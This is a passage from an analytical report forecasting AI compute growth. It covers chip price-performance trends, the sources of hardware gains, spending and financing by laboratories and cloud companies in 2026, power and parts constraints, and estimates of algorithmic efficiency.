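| Del Sozzo and colleagues | the same, 32-bit | 31% |
| *Trends in AI Supercomputers* | leading machines, 2019–2025, 16-bit | 36% |
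| *Trends in AI Supercomputers* | the same, fastest format from 8 to 32 bits | 51% |

These results differ partly because the estimates near 50% include some benefit from shorter number formats. With the format fixed at 16 bits, the two long-run estimates are 36% and 41%. A rate of about 1.4 is the better guess for a period in which laboratories have no shorter formats left to adopt, and 1.5 is reasonable while they are still switching.

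The best-known claim of faster progress, "Huang's law", is about speed, not price. It is named after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and the 2024 version is that speed per chip grew a thousandfold in eight years, or 138% a year. This claim compares 16-bit arithmetic on the P100 with 4-bit arithmetic on a Blackwell chip, and the Blackwell figure assumes that the chip can skip half the calculations because they involve zeros. Del Sozzo and colleagues object that number formats cannot keep getting shorter, so this rate is a bad basis for a forecast.

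*Trends in AI Supercomputers* finds that energy efficiency, measured as 16-bit performance per watt, rose 34% a year, so the same performance took about 25% less energy each year. Nearly all the gain came from better chips, since cooling and power conversion were already efficient. Del Sozzo and colleagues find faster growth of 55% a year for Nvidia's top chips, but their series starts in 2007 and so includes the large jump that came with new AI circuits in 2016 and 2017. The supercomputer series starts after that jump.

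### Where the gains came from

A growth rate is only as durable as the improvements behind it. Nvidia has published a breakdown of its own progress, in slides posted by the National Academies, the American scientific advisory bodies. From 2012 to 2024, the peak speed of a single chip at running trained models rose about 5,000-fold. Nvidia's factors multiply to about 4,800:

| Source of the gain | Factor over 12 years | Can it happen again? |
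|---|---|---|
| Shorter number formats, from 32 bits to 4 | 32 | Two more halvings would reach a single bit |
| Specialised circuits and the instructions that drive them | 12.5 | Mostly not, once they do nearly all the arithmetic |
| Smaller transistors | 3 | Yes, but slowly and at growing expense |
| Skipping zeros | 2 | Only if models still work with more zeros |
| Larger chips | 2 | Yes, but the extra silicon costs money |

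Together the five factors give a doubling every year. Smaller transistors and larger chips, which have the clearest route to further gains, alone give a factor of six, or 1.16-fold a year. But this split probably understates how much smaller transistors contributed, because the specialised circuits are made of transistors and need room on the chip. The split also comes from the company selling the chips and concerns peak speed, not price.

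The specialised circuits, which Nvidia calls Tensor Cores, multiply blocks of numbers at once. The first version, in 2017, multiplied two four-by-four grids and added a third, doing 64 multiplications and additions in one tick of the chip's clock. Nvidia's *Heeding Huang's Law* attributes the 12.5-fold gain to instructions like these, which get more work done with less energy. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) found that moving from ordinary 32-bit arithmetic to 16-bit arithmetic on such circuits made chips about ten times faster, though chip designers can make that move only once.

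Nvidia has also reduced the chip area it gives to uses other than AI. Scientific simulations often need 64-bit arithmetic, which AI does not, and Del Sozzo and colleagues find that 64-bit performance has fallen since the H100 of 2022. Nvidia presumably gave those transistors to shorter number formats, which helps AI buyers. This source of improvement will also run out, because the B300 already has very little 64-bit hardware left to remove.

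An earlier version of Nvidia's breakdown, from a talk by Nvidia (2023), ended with the H100 and a thousandfold gain. The later version ends with Blackwell's B200, which is five times as fast as the H100. Between the two versions, the factor for number formats doubled from 16 to 32, a factor of two for chip size appeared, and the factor for smaller transistors rose only from 2.5 to 3. The shift to 4-bit arithmetic and the doubling of silicon area therefore account for most of the fivefold gain. The larger area does little for price-performance, because buyers have to pay for it.

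Blackwell needed advanced packaging, the technology that joins pieces of silicon and memory into one component. Nvidia's chips had reached the largest size that manufacturing equipment can print, so the company joined two pieces of silicon. Designers can join more, and using smaller pieces saves money because a defect ruins less silicon. Production also depends on packaging capacity. Epoch AI describes a shortage in late 2024 and early 2025, which eased as the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC expanded.

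Memory then became the bottleneck, and it may slow the trend more than anything else. AI chips use high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips placed beside the processor. Bandwidth is the rate at which data can reach the processor. Del Sozzo and colleagues report that memory bandwidth per dollar grew only about 8% a year, compared with 41% for 16-bit speed. A program that spends its time waiting for data therefore gains far less from a new chip than the increase in computing speed suggests. Memory is also in short supply, which has raised its price.

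Memory now accounts for most of the cost of an AI chip's components. Epoch AI estimates that its share of component spending rose from 52% at the start of 2024 to 63% at the end of 2025, while the processor silicon stayed at about 13% to 14%. If every other component became free but memory got no cheaper, component costs would fall by only 37%, a one-time gain of about 1.6-fold. Engineers can get past this limit by designing chips that need less memory for the same work or by making memory cheaper, but not by improving processors alone.

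Del Sozzo and colleagues doubt that the trends they measured will continue at the same rates, because many of the improvements were short-term solutions. The breakdown supports this view for shorter formats and specialised circuits. It is less useful for predicting what might replace these, because it covers only past improvements.

### If chip spending stopped growing

All these estimates describe years when spending on chips was growing. Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI forecasts, argues that hardware progress depends on that growth, because chip companies have needed rapidly rising research budgets to keep improving and they pay for research out of sales. If spending levelled off, Todd expects that research budgets would too, and that efficiency gains would drop to near zero. If he is right, a forecast that stops the growth of S but leaves P rising as before would predict dangerous AI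 too early.

Vladimir Nesov, whose forecast Todd was questioning, uses the long-run price trend as a starting figure to adjust as evidence comes in. He doesn't claim to know what will keep prices falling. He argues that people have always found it hard to predict the next source of improvement, yet prices kept falling, even after growth in the number of transistors per chip had mostly stopped. He also expects some growth in spending to continue for years as more people adopt AI.

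Todd's premise is sound, because Bloom and colleagues found that the number of researchers needed to keep up Moore's law has risen 18-fold. But it doesn't follow that progress would fall to "near zero" if research effort stopped growing. The existing researchers would still make progress, though more slowly as the remaining problems got harder.

A simple model shows how quickly progress would slow. Let g be the growth rate of price-performance before the plateau and n the growth in research effort that was needed to sustain it, both as natural-logarithm rates. Suppose progress is proportional to research effort and gets steadily harder as chips improve. After t years of flat effort, the growth rate is

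g/(1 + nt)

An 18-fold rise in researchers over roughly four decades is about 7% a year, so n is about 0.07. If price-performance was doubling every two years, growth would fall from 41% a year to about 23% after one decade and 16% after two decades. After ten years, a dollar would buy about 14 times as much computing, compared with 32 times on the old trend. If research effort had needed to grow 30% a year, growth would fall to about 10% after a decade, and a dollar would then buy only 5.5 times as much computing.

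So the dispute is mainly about n. Nesov's anchor is a fair approximation for a few years if n is close to 7%, and Todd is nearly right if n is 30% or more. Spending figures for the whole chip industry, including the makers of manufacturing equipment and memory, would help settle the dispute. Nvidia's research budget alone would not settle it, because much of the progress happens at its suppliers.

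It also matters who pays for research into smaller transistors. Todd concedes that mobile phones and other products might fund enough of it. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the four largest AI chip designers used over 90% of the world's supply of advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory, but only about 12% of its most advanced processor silicon. On those figures, a plateau in AI spending would hurt packaging and memory much more than transistors. This supports Todd's concession, but memory is already improving the slowest. The 12% may understate AI's importance to research funding, because AI companies might pay higher margins than phone makers. Their share could also grow.

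A plateau could make price-performance look better for a while, because weak demand or stronger competition might force Nvidia to cut its high profit margins. If a chip's price fell from four times its production cost to twice that cost, price-performance would double without any technical progress. Analysts can distinguish lower margins from technical progress by tracking production cost per unit of performance as well as price. If that cost stopped falling while prices fell, it would support Todd's view.

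The clearest test would be to compare progress before and after chip sales stop growing, either across the industry or in a part of it where they already have. New chip technology takes years to reach the market, so chips sold soon after a plateau would still benefit from research funded during the boom. A few more years of falling prices would therefore not show that Todd was wrong.

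## Measuring how much organisations spend and how long it can grow

Todd and Nesov disagree about what would happen to hardware prices if spending on chips stopped growing. The forecast depends more on whether that growth will stop, because spending on training has been growing much faster than price-performance.

Laboratories publish little about their budgets, so outsiders infer spending from cloud companies' capital spending, chip sales, and estimates of each laboratory's computing and the cost of a training run. All of these have grown quickly, but at different rates.

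### What outsiders can measure

Capital spending, or capex, is what a company pays for things that last, such as buildings and machines. Listed companies report it every quarter, so it is the easiest of these figures to find. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) put AI capex by the hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest cloud data centres, at nearly $700 billion for 2026. Part of that money goes to leases, power contracts and the upkeep of existing systems, so capex can rise well before the supply of computing does. Adding OpenAI's and Anthropic's computing bills to the hyperscalers' capex counts many chips twice, because the rent those laboratories pay helps fund the hyperscalers' chips.

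Chip sales are a more direct measure. Epoch AI counts them in H100 equivalents, dividing each chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic by that of Nvidia's H100. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Because buyers need time to install chips, about 16 million of these were working at the end of the year if installation takes one quarter, or 12 million if it takes two.

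The best evidence of how much computing a single laboratory uses comes from OpenAI, which has disclosed that its data centres had 0.2 gigawatts (GW) of electrical power at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains how to estimate the number of chips from the power. An H100 draws about 1,450 watts, including its share of the surrounding equipment, so 1.9 GW would run about 1.3 million of them. The newer GB200 draws about 2,090 watts but does the work of 2.53 H100s, so 1.9 GW of GB200s alone would equal about 2.3 million H100s. Epoch AI assumes that the mix of chips OpenAI added each year matched Nvidia's sales, and estimates a total of 1.74 million H100 equivalents (90% interval 1.25 to 2.19 million).

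Spending gives a second estimate. OpenAI reportedly paid $16.3 billion for cloud computing in 2025, and its spending rate at the end of the year was enough to rent 1.64 million H100 equivalents at the prices of the time. That is close to the estimate based on power, but the two methods agree less well for the end of 2024, when the estimate is 506,000 from spending and 384,000 from power. OpenAI's estimated growth in computing during 2025 is therefore 3.2-fold based on spending and 4.5-fold based on power. Forecasts depend on this growth rate, so the close match for the end of 2025 does less to support them than it seems to.

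Anthropic is harder to measure. Epoch AI based its 2024 estimate on Anthropic's reported cloud bill, but its 2025 estimate on a figure of 1.4 GW from a memo that OpenAI, Anthropic's rival, wrote for investors. Together the estimates imply 5.7-fold growth in a year when the cloud bill grew only 2.7-fold. Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year or found cheaper chips, but the change of method could also explain some of the difference.

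Epoch AI has published estimates for five laboratories. Dividing them by the two figures for working chips gives each laboratory's share of the world's AI computing:

| Laboratory | Millions of H100 equivalents, end of 2025 (90% interval) | Share of 16 million | Share of 12 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 (1.25–2.19) | 11% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 (1.01–2.55) | 10% | 13% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 (0.84–1.72) | 7% | 10% |
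| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 (0.61–1.64) | 6% | 8% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 (0.55–0.70) | 4% | 5% |

The estimated cost of a training run depends on how the analyst counts the cost of hardware that the laboratory will use again. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, prefer the amortised cost, which is the value that the hardware loses during the run plus the cost of electricity. They assume that chips lose about 28% of their value a year as better ones come out. A three-month run on $1 billion of hardware therefore costs about $80 million before electricity. For GPT-4, they estimate an amortised cost of $40 million and a hardware purchase cost of $800 million.

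The accounting identity should use the amortised cost, while the purchase cost shows how much money somebody has to raise before training can begin. From 2016 to 2023, the amortised cost grew 2.4-fold a year, the purchase cost 2.5-fold, and costs based on cloud rental prices 2.6-fold. The growth rates are more reliable than any single cost, since Cottier and colleagues think their figures for models trained on GPUs are accurate only to within a factor of three or four.

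### Why training costs outgrow chip sales

In November 2026, Epoch AI reported that the computing capacity of AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. It puts the growth of training costs at 3.5-fold a year.

The gap between these rates is wider than it appears, because one is measured in computing and the other in dollars. With price-performance rising 1.49-fold a year, buyers need only about 1.7 times as much money to get 2.5 times as much computing, which is consistent with the growth in hyperscalers' capex of about 70% a year. The cost of the leading training runs has therefore roughly doubled each year relative to the world's spending on AI chips.

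Spending on the largest training runs could grow faster than total spending on chips because it started as a tiny share of that total. Developers have acquired a larger share of the world's chips, used more of their chips on a single model, and trained for longer. None of these increases can continue indefinitely. If a training run costs 1% of a year's chip spending and that share doubles every year, it passes 100% within seven years.

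The two rates also cover different years. Epoch AI's trend for training compute begins in 2020 and includes the surge of 2023, while the 2.5-fold figure starts after that surge. Epoch AI has little data on the training of closed models since early 2025, so the training trend may not describe the most recent ones.

A slowdown in sales takes time to affect laboratories, because they can use older working chips as well as new ones. By the end of 2025, chipmakers had sold 20 million H100 equivalents, roughly 13 million of them that year. If sales grew 2.5-fold in 2026, to 33 million, the total would rise 2.7-fold to about 53 million. If sales then stayed at 33 million a year, and nobody retired any chips, the total would still grow 1.6-fold in 2027 and 1.4-fold in 2028.

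It isn't clear whether sales growth is still slowing. Epoch AI sees some evidence that it is, but the change is not statistically significant. It may be a lull between chip generations, since Nvidia had not recorded any sales of its next chips, called Rubin, by the end of July. Google's chips were selling faster than ever. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom, which supplies them, shipped twice as much computing capacity in the third quarter of 2026 as in the second.

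### Taking chips from other users

A laboratory's computing equals the world's AI computing times the laboratory's share of it, so its growth is the product of the growth in each. Suppose a laboratory starts with 12% of the world's AI computing, which is within Epoch AI's range for OpenAI at the end of 2025, and can never hold more than 48%. Going from 12% to 48% multiplies its computing by four, on top of any growth in the world total, but the laboratory can do this only once.

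How long a laboratory can keep increasing its share of the world's computing depends on how fast chipmakers add to the total. If the laboratory quadruples its computing every year while the world's triples, its share grows by a third each year and reaches the 48% ceiling after 4.8 years. If the world's computing grows only 2.5-fold a year, the laboratory reaches the ceiling in just under three years, and its annual growth then falls from fourfold to 2.5-fold. A slowdown in chip production therefore has little effect on the leading laboratories at first, but a large effect once they reach the ceiling.

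Raising the ceiling to 96%, close to a monopoly, adds only a year and a half in the second case. Competition matters more than the exact ceiling, because the leading laboratories all draw on the same reserve. In an illustration by Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's computing between them, quadruple their computing each year while the world's total triples, and use about 80% of that total within five years.

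Some of this is already happening. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, about 300,000 H100 equivalents, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. Colossus 1 alone increased the computing power Anthropic was using at the end of 2025 by a quarter, using chips that already existed.

Laboratories also push up the price of computing when they bid against each other. Chip rental prices rose about 30% in the first months of 2026. After that rise, a laboratory that triples its budget gets only 2.3 times as much computing as before. A forecaster who calculates price-performance from the purchase price of chips will miss this increase, although long contracts protect laboratories from part of it.

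Once a laboratory can no longer increase its share of the industry's chips, it can keep quadrupling its computing power each year only if the whole industry does the same. With price-performance rising 1.49-fold a year, capital spending on AI would have to grow 2.7-fold a year. Spending would then rise from Epoch AI's rough figure of $1 trillion for 2027 to about $19 trillion in 2030, more than a sixth of today's world economy. Epoch AI concludes that such growth would be feasible only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

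### The money in late 2026

The largest cloud companies are close to spending all the cash they generate. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* projected in June 2026 that the combined capital expenditure of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter.

Alphabet, Google's parent, had already passed that point. Its capex reached a record $51.4 billion in the third quarter (Gerut, 2026, *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*), but its operations brought in only $42.3 billion. That left free cash flow, which is operating cash minus capex, at minus $9.1 billion. Free cash flow had turned negative the quarter before, for the first time in Alphabet's 22 years as a public company, according to CNA's *Alphabet stock sinks as search woes cause revenue miss, cash burn worsens*. The shares fell 12.64% the day after the third-quarter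 results (EconoTimes, 2026, *Alphabet Shares Fall 12.64% as Quarterly Spending Tops Cash Flow*), though disappointing advertising sales also played a part.

Alphabet can afford a shortfall of this size. IBTimes UK's *Investors Dump Alphabet Stock After Profit Miss* notes that the quarter included a $5.2 billion payment for a European fine, without which the shortfall would have been $3.9 billion. The company was also stockpiling AI chips to sell, which uses cash but doesn't count as capex. It still made a profit of $26.2 billion and held $265.1 billion in cash and marketable securities.

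Sustaining this growth is difficult. To meet its plan for 2026, Alphabet would have to spend another $63 to $73 billion in the fourth quarter (Rijo, 2026, *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*). It intends to spend significantly more in 2027. One investment manager quoted by CNA thinks a budget of $300 billion could frighten investors. Yet that would be only about 50% more than in 2026, a smaller increase than the 70% a year that has supported the growth in chip sales.

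Other companies have less room to increase spending. Fakti, a Bulgarian news site, reports that CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, paid $846 million in interest in the third quarter and that its chief executive has ruled out expanding without regard to cost. Shares in IREN, a smaller rival, fell 42% in a month. But Microsoft, which reported results on the same day as Alphabet, had more free cash flow than analysts had expected, and its shares rose.

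OpenAI has also found it harder to raise money. CzechCrunch's *OpenAI se topí ve ztrátách, Anthropic mu byznysově utíká*, citing the Wall Street Journal, puts OpenAI's third-quarter revenue at $10 billion and its operating loss at $10.9 billion. The company sought $30 billion from investors in the autumn, lowered its target to $20 billion and raised less than half of the original sum. Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion and an operating loss of $567 million. It planned a stock-market listing that could raise up to $100 billion, although at a lower valuation than bankers had discussed in the summer.

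But Anthropic borrowed easily earlier in the year. When it announced a $50 billion building programme in November 2025, its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt that lenders have since committed to the programme. About $34.5 billion of it pays for more than a gigawatt of Google's chips. A company set up for the purpose borrows the money, buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years, and the lease payments repay the lenders. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom covers most of the loss on $30 billion of the debt. The lenders without that protection, who are also repaid last, charge 8.5% interest, compared with 5.75% on the largest protected portion.

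In a case study published in August, before the share prices fell, Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on computing growth. By its own figures, the chip loan depended heavily on Broadcom's guarantee, with only 13% unprotected. Broadcom and its partners want to use the same structure for more than 20 GW of computing by 2028. On similar terms, Broadcom would be guaranteeing about $600 billion, less whatever the laboratories had already repaid.

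SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry, has since lowered its forecast of spending on AI chips. It now expects the world to spend $758 billion in 2028, 28% less than it previously forecast, and $923 billion in 2030, 40% less, according to EconoTimes' *SemiAnalysis Cuts 2030 AI Accelerator Spending Forecast to $923 Billion* (2026). Its main reasons are that the laboratories added revenue more slowly in the third quarter and that debt and equity are scarcer, especially for projects not backed by a hyperscaler.

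This is compatible with the Anthropic case, because a project can still borrow if a rich company guarantees the debt, while projects without a guarantor are struggling. SemiAnalysis's revisions fit this pattern. It left its forecast of Broadcom's shipments unchanged but cut its 2030 estimate of Nvidia's computing revenue by 66%, partly because Nvidia sells more to small cloud companies. If SemiAnalysis is right, how fast computing grows will depend on how much risk a few large companies accept.

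### What the laboratories have promised to buy

Nvidia's chief executive said in August that OpenAI had committed to 12 GW of computing by 2030, which would cost about $456 billion at Epoch AI's estimate of $38 billion per gigawatt of data centre. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, counts all kinds of deals and gives totals of $750 billion for OpenAI and $517 billion for Anthropic. Together these come to about $1.27 trillion, close to Bloomberg Opinion's total of $1.3 trillion by the end of 2030.

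Large commitments do not necessarily mean continued fast growth. To go from 1.9 GW at the end of 2025 to 12 GW at the end of 2030, OpenAI's power capacity would need to grow only 1.45-fold a year. If computing per watt improves by a third annually, OpenAI's computing would roughly double each year, compared with the fourfold growth of 2024 and 2025. The commitment may well be a minimum, because OpenAI also buys from other suppliers and has forecast internally that it will have a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027. To reach 12 GW by the end of that year, power alone would have to grow 2.5-fold a year.

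Whether the laboratories can pay depends on their revenue. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion in August. The two companies' figures are not fully comparable, because Anthropic counts everything customers pay for its models through cloud companies, while OpenAI counts only its own share. The paper also reports signs that growth slowed during the year. Bloomberg Opinion reports that Anthropic's revenue grew about 50% in the third quarter, down from a quarterly rate of 140% earlier in the year.

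Growth of 50% a quarter is still fivefold a year, and the laboratories could meet their computing commitments with far less. Together they took in about $27 billion in the third quarter, an annual rate of $108 billion. If revenue in 2027 were 50% above that rate and then grew 50% a year, it would total $1.3 trillion from 2027 to 2030, just enough to cover the commitments if the laboratories spent nothing on staff or anything else. At 30% a year, the total would be about $870 billion, and they would have to borrow heavily or break their commitments. Cheaper competitors make slower growth more likely. In a September survey of 200 companies cited by Bloomberg Opinion, open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, accounted for more than a third of business use, up from 23% a year earlier.

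Forecasters can also overestimate future chip sales by adding up what each chipmaker expects to sell. On 17 November Sam Altman said that chipmakers were overestimating OpenAI's demand because each assumed it would supply all of OpenAI's chips, according to 格隆汇's *奥特曼：芯片厂商在高估OpenAI需求* (2026), a report from a Chinese financial news service. He said that when the industry had in effect one supplier, that supplier could ask companies like his what they expected to need. With several suppliers, the same order can appear in several plans. If three chipmakers each plan to supply all 10 GW that a customer will buy, their plans add up to 30 GW.

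Fakti also reports that Altman expects the need for computing to keep rising in the long term and sees supply as still behind demand in the short term, so his warning was not a prediction that demand would fall. It is a reason to trust laboratories' budgets and signed contracts more than suppliers' sales targets.

### Electricity, construction and parts

Even a laboratory with plenty of money needs somewhere to run its chips. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for power at one site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, or grown 2.3-fold a year. Epoch AI also finds that the record for computing at one site has doubled every seven months, or grown 3.3-fold a year. Computing has grown faster than power because chips now do more work per watt.

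Energy made up only 2% to 6% of the development costs that Cottier and colleagues estimated for four models, so a developer could pay double the usual rate for energy to open a site sooner. But sites with a large power connection and permits are much scarcer. Anthropic's partners borrowed $15.2 billion for five data centres with several developers, partly because those developers already controlled such sites.

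In the longer run, the amount of electricity needed becomes a problem. If the 20 million H100 equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were as efficient as OpenAI's mix of Nvidia chips, they would draw about 21 GW. If the world's computing grew 2.5-fold a year and computing per watt grew 1.4-fold, demand would approach 400 GW by the end of 2030, which is most of the average electricity consumption of the United States. Power companies could supply several more years of growth, but they probably couldn't keep up with this rate until the end of the decade.

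A gigawatt-scale data centre takes about 2.1 years to build. Companies can build many at once, so this doesn't cap growth, but changes in finance take time to affect capacity. Most of the capacity that will open in 2027 was already under construction when Alphabet's shares fell, and a project that fails to find lenders in November 2026 would have opened around the end of 2028. Sites can also open late, and SemiAnalysis's new forecast includes regulatory setbacks and a delay to 5.8 GW of American capacity, three times what OpenAI had at the end of 2025. SemiAnalysis gave these delays less weight than revenue and finance.

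For 2027, the supply of parts looks like a tighter limit than money. Only about 12% of the most advanced processor silicon goes to AI, so AI chip designers could get up to eight times as much by outbidding phone makers, which would be another one-time gain. They already use nearly all the high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, so a large increase in either would require new factories.

Suppliers' order books support this. Fakti reports that the memory maker Micron has contracted more than 75% of its deliveries for fiscal 2027 and will not say when supply will catch up with demand. Coherent, which makes optical parts for data centres, has sold nearly all its capacity for 2027. AMD, Nvidia's main rival in GPUs, says demand exceeds supply and expects its revenue to grow by more than 80% in 2027.

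Higher sales do not always mean more computing power, though. Micron's quarterly revenue rose almost fivefold in a year, probably in large part because of higher prices. When memory becomes more expensive, capex rises without buying more chips. SemiAnalysis expects this cost pressure to ease somewhat, and has lowered its estimates of Broadcom's selling prices because of cheaper memory.

### Can growth last until 2030?

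According to Epoch AI's dashboard, the main trends in AI scaling "appear set to continue through 2030". GPT-4, released in 2023, had an amortised training cost of about $40 million. If the cost of a leading training run grew 3.5-fold a year from there, it would reach about $260 billion in 2030. Even in a year-long run, the hardware would lose only about 28% of its value, so the developer would need more than $900 billion of hardware. SemiAnalysis expects the entire world to spend about that much on AI chips in 2030.

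The estimate for GPT-4 could be four times too high, in which case the run would need about $230 billion of hardware. A company that dominated the industry could conceivably afford that. At the 2.4-fold annual growth that Cottier and colleagues measured, the run would cost only about $18 billion. Large training runs could therefore keep growing until 2030, but 3.5-fold annual growth until then would require either an extraordinary concentration of the world's chips or a much larger industry than SemiAnalysis forecasts.

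Some banks expect the AI spending boom to continue, but their forecasts don't imply that spending will keep growing as fast. The Straits Times' *Investor scrutiny of the AI spending boom is rising* reports that Nomura sees a 75% chance that the spending race will not stop, and that Morgan Stanley expects American AI capex to be higher in 2027 than in 2026. Both forecasts could be right even if spending growth fell from 70% a year to 10%.

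SemiAnalysis's forecast implies about that rate for later in the decade, with growth of only 10% a year from 2028 to 2030. Its previous forecast implied 21% a year over the same period, so it expected a sharp slowdown even before the bad news of the autumn. At 10% growth, with price-performance improving 1.4-fold to 1.5-fold a year, the computing capacity of new chips would grow 1.5-fold to 1.7-fold a year from 2028 to 2030, instead of 2.5-fold.

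A reasonable forecast is that computing sales will grow about 2.5-fold a year through 2027, supported by orders and construction already under way, and between 1.5-fold and 2.5-fold a year after that. The lower end is more likely unless the laboratories' revenue growth picks up again or lenders resume financing projects without a guarantor. A leading laboratory could still grow faster than the industry. If it doubled its share of the world's computing between 2028 and 2030, industry growth of 1.6-fold a year would mean growth of about 2.3-fold a year for that laboratory, but it would have less room to grow by increasing its share in the following decade.

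## Measuring what labs' research effort adds

Laboratories divide their computing among training, experiments and serving customers, so one that doubles its computing may not put twice as much into its next model. The experiments lead to better methods, which raise algorithmic efficiency (the A in the accounting identity). This efficiency may be growing as fast as spending on training, but analysts know much less about it.

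### Where the computing goes

OpenAI spent about $6.8 billion on computing in 2024, of which about $5 billion went to R&D and $1.8 billion to running models for customers. Epoch AI pieced these figures together from press reports of documents OpenAI showed investors, which included projections for the last quarter. The final training runs for the models OpenAI released cost only about $500 million.

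That last figure is rough. For GPT-4.5, Epoch AI assumed that 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips ran for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The lowest values in these ranges give a cost of about $130 million, and the highest give nearly $1.2 billion. Even the highest cost would be less than a quarter of the year's spending on R&D computing.

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, looked for the same pattern at two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which had to publish accounts when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. They estimated what each released model cost to train by dividing the estimated FLOP used by the number a chip completes in an hour in practice, then multiplying by the chip's hourly rent.

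| Company | Period | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

MiniMax's higher share depends heavily on a guess about one model, Hailuo 02, whose training may have cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to about 12%. A company behind the leaders might need fewer experiments because it can copy what worked for them, but Z.ai is also behind and spends about the same share on final runs as OpenAI. Denain and Wu also warn that they measured dollars rather than operations. Chips sit idle more often during experiments, so final runs probably account for a larger share of the operations than of the money.

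A laboratory that spends only 10% of its R&D computing on final training runs could raise that share to 50% and make its next run five times larger without buying more chips. It could do this only once, and its research would suffer, but forecasters should allow for the possibility when a laboratory is close to a threshold.

These splits also date from when budgets were much smaller. Anthropic alone was spending close to $40 billion a year on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

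Research staff are the other main input. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects estimates that total staff at frontier laboratories grew by a factor of two to three a year between 2023 and 2025. The estimates cover all employees, so the number of researchers may have grown at a different rate.

### A better model from a smaller run

OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, outperformed GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks, including coding and search, but probably took less computing power to train. By contrast, OpenAI had trained each earlier full generation of GPT with about 100 times more computing power than the one before.

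Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the reduction to a change in how OpenAI divided its effort between two stages of training. In pre-training a model learns to predict text, and in post-training it learns to follow instructions and solve problems. Until recently most developers used about 100 times as much computing for pre-training as for post-training. From around September 2024, new methods for teaching models to reason step by step made post-training far more productive, and developers could reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training.

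As an illustration, Epoch AI supposes that GPT-4.5 took $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training. In this example, the new methods would have produced an equally good model with $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training. In the accounting identity, S falls ninefold and A rises ninefold. A forecaster who looked only at the size of the final run would have expected a much worse model.

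Epoch AI thinks that GPT-5 probably took more computing in total to develop than GPT-4.5, even though its training run was smaller. OpenAI's spending on R&D computing was projected to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. The new methods required many experiments and a lot of specially made training data. Applying them to a model as large as GPT-4.5 would have taken longer, and OpenAI was in a hurry because Anthropic's models were better at coding than its own.

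Savings like this are partly temporary. Expanding post-training took little extra compute because it started so small, but by one estimate it was growing tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training would grow from 1% of pre-training compute to 100% in eight months, and further growth would then require large amounts of compute. For this reason, Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to use more training compute than GPT-5, and probably more than GPT-4.5.

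The largest training runs did not always produce the best models. In the two and a half years after GPT-4's release, the largest runs grew fivefold a year, but most of the best models used less than three times GPT-4's training compute. GPT-5 was an extreme case of this.

### How analysts estimate algorithmic efficiency

To estimate algorithmic efficiency from published models, an analyst needs each model's training compute, capability score and release date. The simplest method is to pick a level of capability and find the models that reached it with the least compute at each date. The slope of a line drawn through those models is the rate of progress.

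The trend line is often fitted to very few models, so it can give absurd results. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the compute. At that rate, compute efficiency would improve 5¹²-fold, or about 240 million-fold, in a year.

The alternative is to fit one equation to all the models. Suppose a capability score rises by k for each unit of the natural logarithm of compute, and by Δb each year when compute stays the same. The yearly gain in efficiency is then

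e^(Δb/k)

For the first LLaMA models, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* finds a k of 0.18 and a Δb of 0.30, which gives a fivefold gain a year. If k were 0.12, the same Δb would give a twelvefold gain. A small error in k has a large effect because the less extra compute seems to help, the more of the observed progress the equation attributes to better methods.

The estimates therefore vary widely. Ho and colleagues' study of language models gave about threefold a year, and rerunning it on updated data widened the 95% interval to between 1.5-fold and 64-fold. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gives sixfold as its main estimate. Anson Ho, the first author of both papers, gives a best guess of tenfold in his essay for Epoch AI, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and 50-fold.

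Ho's guess is higher than threefold partly because it includes post-training, which the older study left out. Nobody can measure post-training's contribution well, because public data on the compute it uses are so scarce. Ho also reports the objection that his equation assumed every laboratory had equally good methods at any given date. That assumption is plainly false, and correcting it might reduce the estimated growth rate by as much as a factor of nine.

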